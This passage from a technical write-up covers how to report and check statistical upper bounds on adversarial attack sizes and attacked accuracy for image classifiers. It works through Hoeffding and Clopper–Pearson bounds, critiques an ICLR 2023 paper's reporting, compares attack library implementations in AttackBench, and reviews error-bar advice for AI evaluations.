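| Kumar and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Accuracy over the population | Every shift within an average budget | Images and noise |
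| Cohen and colleagues | Prediction on one image | Every change within a radius | Noise |
| Sinha and colleagues, certificate | Mean loss over the population | Every shift within an average budget | Training sample |
| Blohm and colleagues, exact verifier | Share of confident but fragile predictions | Every change within a distance | Sample of inputs |
| Blohm and colleagues, attack | Share of confident predictions that the attack can change | One attack | Sample of inputs |
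| Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari | Share of sentences an attacker can flip | Every small rewrite, in a linear approximation | Sample of sentences |
| Zhou and colleagues | Performance on altered prompts | Most random variants | Prompts and variants |

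## Reporting the bound and checking a published one

An upper bound such as 0.1876 takes one line to compute, but readers can check it only if the authors report the numbers used to compute it and say what each one represents.

### What to report

A complete report states:

- the attack, the library and version, and all settings that differ from the defaults;
- the model under attack;
- the norm and the scale of the inputs, such as pixels from 0 to 1;
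- the population that the claim is about;
- the number of inputs n and how the researchers drew them, including any they left out;
- how failed searches and already misclassified inputs enter the average;
- the range R and the rule that guarantees it;
- the test-set average;
- the failure probability δ, and whether the inequality is one-sided or two-sided;
- the number of thresholds that the stated confidence covers;
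- how often the attack succeeds, and the accuracy it leaves.

A reader can recompute the bound from the average, n, R, δ and the form of the inequality, but needs the other items to interpret it.

A report needs to identify the attack's implementation as well as its name, because libraries implement the same attack differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. Each was scored by how close its changes came to the smallest that any of the attacks found, with 100 as the best possible score. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack scored 96.0 in the library AdvLib, 84.8 in IBM's ART and 65.3 in TorchAttacks. All three versions fooled the network on at least 99.5% of the images, so their success rates would not have revealed the difference.

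### A model statement

For the invented example, a full statement could read:

> We ran the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack (library, version, default settings) on classifier M, with pixels scaled to [0, 1]. The attacker changes an image only if the change is smaller than γ = 0.5, a threshold we fixed in advance. Otherwise the image stays unchanged and counts as size zero. Failed searches and images that M already misclassifies also count as zero. The 10,000 test images are independent draws from source S, and we did not use them to train M or tune the attack. The average attack size was 0.180 (standard error 0.00125). Because every size lies in [0, 0.5], Hoeffding's one-sided inequality with δ = 0.01 gives a margin of 0.0076. With 99% confidence, the expected attack size over S is at most 0.1876. This bound applies only to γ = 0.5. The search succeeded on every image, and the attacker changed 90%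 of them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 10%, with a separate 99% upper bound of 10.7% (Clopper–Pearson).

The standard error lets a reader compute a sharper bound than Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use it. Multiplying the squared standard error by n gives the sample variance, 0.0156, which is the remaining input to the empirical Bernstein formula.

### Three faulty statements

The sentence "The expected attack size is 0.18" presents the average over 10,000 test images as a fact about the population. The author can instead write that the average *on the test set* was 0.18, which needs no margin, or that the expected size is at most 0.1876 with 99% confidence.

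An attack with an average size of about 0.1876 worked in the experiment, which is evidence of weakness. It is therefore wrong to report that "the model is certified robust to average perturbations of 0.1876, with 99% confidence." A correct version is "An attack with an expected size of at most 0.1876, at 99% confidence, reduced the model's accuracy on the test images to 10%."

An author who computes a separate 99% bound at each of 20 thresholds shouldn't call the resulting curve of accuracy against attack size "99% reliable", because the 99% doesn't apply to all 20 bounds at once. The author can either write "each bound holds separately with 99% confidence" or widen the margins with the union bound. Widening them raises the bound at γ = 0.5 from 0.1876 to 0.1897. Neither option covers the accuracies on the vertical axis, which need their own intervals.

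### Checking the ICLR 2023 paper

The table compares the list with what Kumar and colleagues report about the attack on their undefended model.

| Item | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Attack and settings | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 from ART, default settings except a batch size of 256 |
| Model | "Undefended", with no separate description |
| Norm and scale | ℓ2; pixel scale given only for the colour shifts |
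| Population and inputs | CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, no n |
| Failed searches | Original image returned, so size zero |
| Range | Missing |
| Averages and margins | Missing; only their sums appear, as points on a graph |
| Confidence | 99% upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality; one- or two-sided formula not specified |
| Thresholds | "A sweep of values", number missing |
| Success rate | Missing |
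| Uncertainty in attacked accuracy | Missing |

For the adaptive attack on the protected models, they do give the range, min(2, 1/γ). They also say that they computed a 99% bound "for each γ", which accurately describes separate bounds. They evaluate this attack on 10% of each dataset but don't explain how they chose the images.

Most of the gaps in the table are omissions, and a reader can fill several of them. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and the threshold rule implies the range [0, γ]. Kumar and colleagues don't make the false claim that the whole curve is 99% reliable. They do once mistakenly call the function ψ convex when they explain Theorem 1 in words. The proof needs ψ to be concave, but the mistake doesn't affect the proof.

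Kumar and colleagues' abstract concludes that the certified accuracy of a protected model is higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended model under a shift. The omissions are most likely to overturn this conclusion if the plotted points include no margins at all. The certified accuracy falls with the budget at a rate of at most about 0.4/σ, because ψ is steepest at zero. With noise of σ = 0.25, moving a point to the right by 0.01 therefore lowers the certified accuracy there by at most 1.6 percentage points.

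If n = 10,000, covering both axes at 20 thresholds takes margins of 0.0102 for the attack size at γ = 0.5 and 2.04 points for the accuracy. Together they would narrow the gap by less than four points. In the invented example, where the protected model's clean accuracy is 80%, the gap would shrink from about 42 points to 38. Kumar and colleagues call their gap large but don't give a figure for it. A gap that looks large on a graph of accuracy would remain after this correction.

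The omissions matter more where the curves are close together. With no attack, an undefended model is usually more accurate than a smoothed one, so the curves should cross at some small budget. The missing intervals leave the exact crossing point slightly uncertain.

The choice of library does not threaten the conclusion either. ART's version of the attack uses two backward passes per step when one would be enough, so the limit on passes in *AttackBench* restricted it, and its score of 84.8 may understate its performance with default settings. In any case, a weak attack would mean that the true gap is wider.

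The missing margins matter more in the graphs of the adaptive attack, where they could be as large as 0.096 and could make the protected models look more robust than the data show. A reader can't subtract the margin without knowing n. The omission doesn't affect the comparison with the certificates, but it makes the graphs less reliable for estimating the protected models' actual robustness.

Kumar and colleagues do report standard errors over five runs for their poisoned-data experiments. They could have added intervals for the attacked accuracy without running new experiments, because computing them takes only the number of correct predictions and n.

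### How benchmarks summarise attack sizes

Researchers usually report the success rate of attacks that have a preset budget, and the mean or median size of the change for attacks that search for the smallest one. Cinà and colleagues object that these figures don't allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of attack, and that a success rate or a median gives little information about what happens at larger budgets. They instead plot the model's accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve.

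This area is an average attack size, because each correctly classified image counts towards the accuracy until the budget reaches the size of the change that fools it, and so contributes that size to the average. In the invented example, the accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 0.1, 60% up to 0.2, 30% up to 0.4 and 10% up to 0.8. The area is 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.26, which is the mean minimal perturbation.

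The budget in these curves is a cap on every image, whereas the budget in Kumar and colleagues' graphs is an average. A reader can convert one into the other. For a strategic attacker with threshold γ,

average attack size = area up to γ − γ × accuracy at γ.

This is the formula for μ(γ) from the section on what can invalidate the bound, rewritten in terms of accuracy. For γ = 0.5 it gives 0.23 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.18. A reader who knows n can therefore compute a Hoeffding bound for an average budget from a published curve.

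The *AttackBench* score is a ratio of two areas within the rectangle whose height is the clean accuracy and whose width is the budget at which the best attack leaves no accuracy. It divides the area above the attack's curve by the area above the best attack's curve. In the invented example, an attack whose changes were always twice as large as necessary would score (0.8 − 0.44)/(0.8 − 0.26) = 67%, close to the score of the TorchAttacks version.

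Cinà and colleagues give these scores without intervals. With 10,000 images, sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference of 11 or 31 points between libraries, but it might explain the differences among the three highest scores for ℓ2 attacks on the same network, which are 98.9, 98.9 and 98.7. The width of the rectangle can't serve as R in a Hoeffding bound, because it comes from the largest size observed on the test images. A cap chosen in advance could serve as R, but the bound would then apply only to sizes clipped at that cap.

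### Mean and median

The median attack size is the size that half of the inputs do not exceed. We can bound it from above without knowing the range of sizes, because the bound depends only on how many test inputs have sizes below the population median. Each input has at most a 50% chance of being below it, so in a test set of n inputs, the number below it behaves at worst like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. In 10,000 tosses, the chance of 5,117 or more heads is just under 1%. The 5,117th smallest size in a test set of 10,000 inputs is therefore a 99% upper bound on the median.

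For the minimal perturbations in the example, this bound is 0.2, the same as the test-set median. If the hardest tenth of the images needed changes of 50 instead of 0.8, the mean would rise from 0.26 to 5.18, but the bound on the median would still be 0.2. The bound would stay finite if the researcher recorded up to 4,883 failed searches as infinite. The impossibility result for the mean doesn't apply to the median, because a rare group of inputs can shift the median's position in the ranking only by the group's share of the population, however large the perturbations those inputs need.

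The same insensitivity makes the median useless for a claim about an average budget. The Wasserstein distance is an average, and by the pairing argument it is at most the mean attack size. With a threshold of 0.15, the strategic attacker in the example leaves 60% of the images unchanged, so the median attack size is zero. Plotting the median would suggest that the attacker reduced accuracy to 60% with an attack of size zero, when the mean size was 0.04.

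A bound on the mean also limits the median. By Markov's inequality, at most half of the inputs can have a size of twice the mean or more, so the median is at most twice the mean. A median of 0.2 limits the mean only if the range is known. With the pixel limits of CIFAR-10, the mean could still be as high as 27.8.

If the median minimal perturbation is 0.2, an attack that can change every image by up to 0.2 can fool the model on at least half of the images.

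### Error bars in AI evaluation

Most recent advice on error bars is about language models answering test questions, but much of it also applies to attack sizes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as draws from a much larger unseen population, as in the definition of μ. He recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every average. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, he recommends also reporting the number of groups and using a standard error that accounts for the grouping. On one reading test, this made the standard error three times as large. The title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning the precision of such evaluations, reflects a similar concern.

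To compare two models tested on the same questions, Miller advises averaging the difference between their scores on each question. If the models tend to find the same questions hard, this gives a smaller standard error than treating their two averages as independent. The same method works for two attacks on the same images, but it barely tightens the Hoeffding bound. The difference between two sizes in [0, 0.5] can range from −0.5 to 0.5, so R doubles to 1 and the margin for 10,000 images is 0.0152, only slightly below the 0.0163 from bounding each attack separately. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.02, the empirical Bernstein margin would be 0.0019.

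According to the author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), researchers should state what source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. If they haven't verified that the errors are normal, they should preferably report "2-sigma" error bars rather than claim a 96% confidence interval. The confidence level of a Hoeffding bound can be reported without that check, but it depends on independent inputs and a known range, so the report should state those assumptions too.

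Miller's intervals use the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated right-or-wrong answers for many true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also fell short of 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal formula, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide.

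Their main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. They also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. But these results are averages over many accuracies, whereas Clopper–Pearson guarantees its confidence level for every accuracy.

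For attacked accuracy, that guarantee can cost almost nothing. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 images right under attack. The one-sided 99% upper bounds are:

| Method | Upper bound on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 17.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 19.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 19.1% |
| Wilson | 19.2% |
| Hoeffding | 25.2% |

These recommendations are for right-or-wrong scores, so Hoeffding's inequality is the only method in the table that gives a guaranteed bound on a mean attack size. With 100 images and a known range, Gaffke's bound also gives one.
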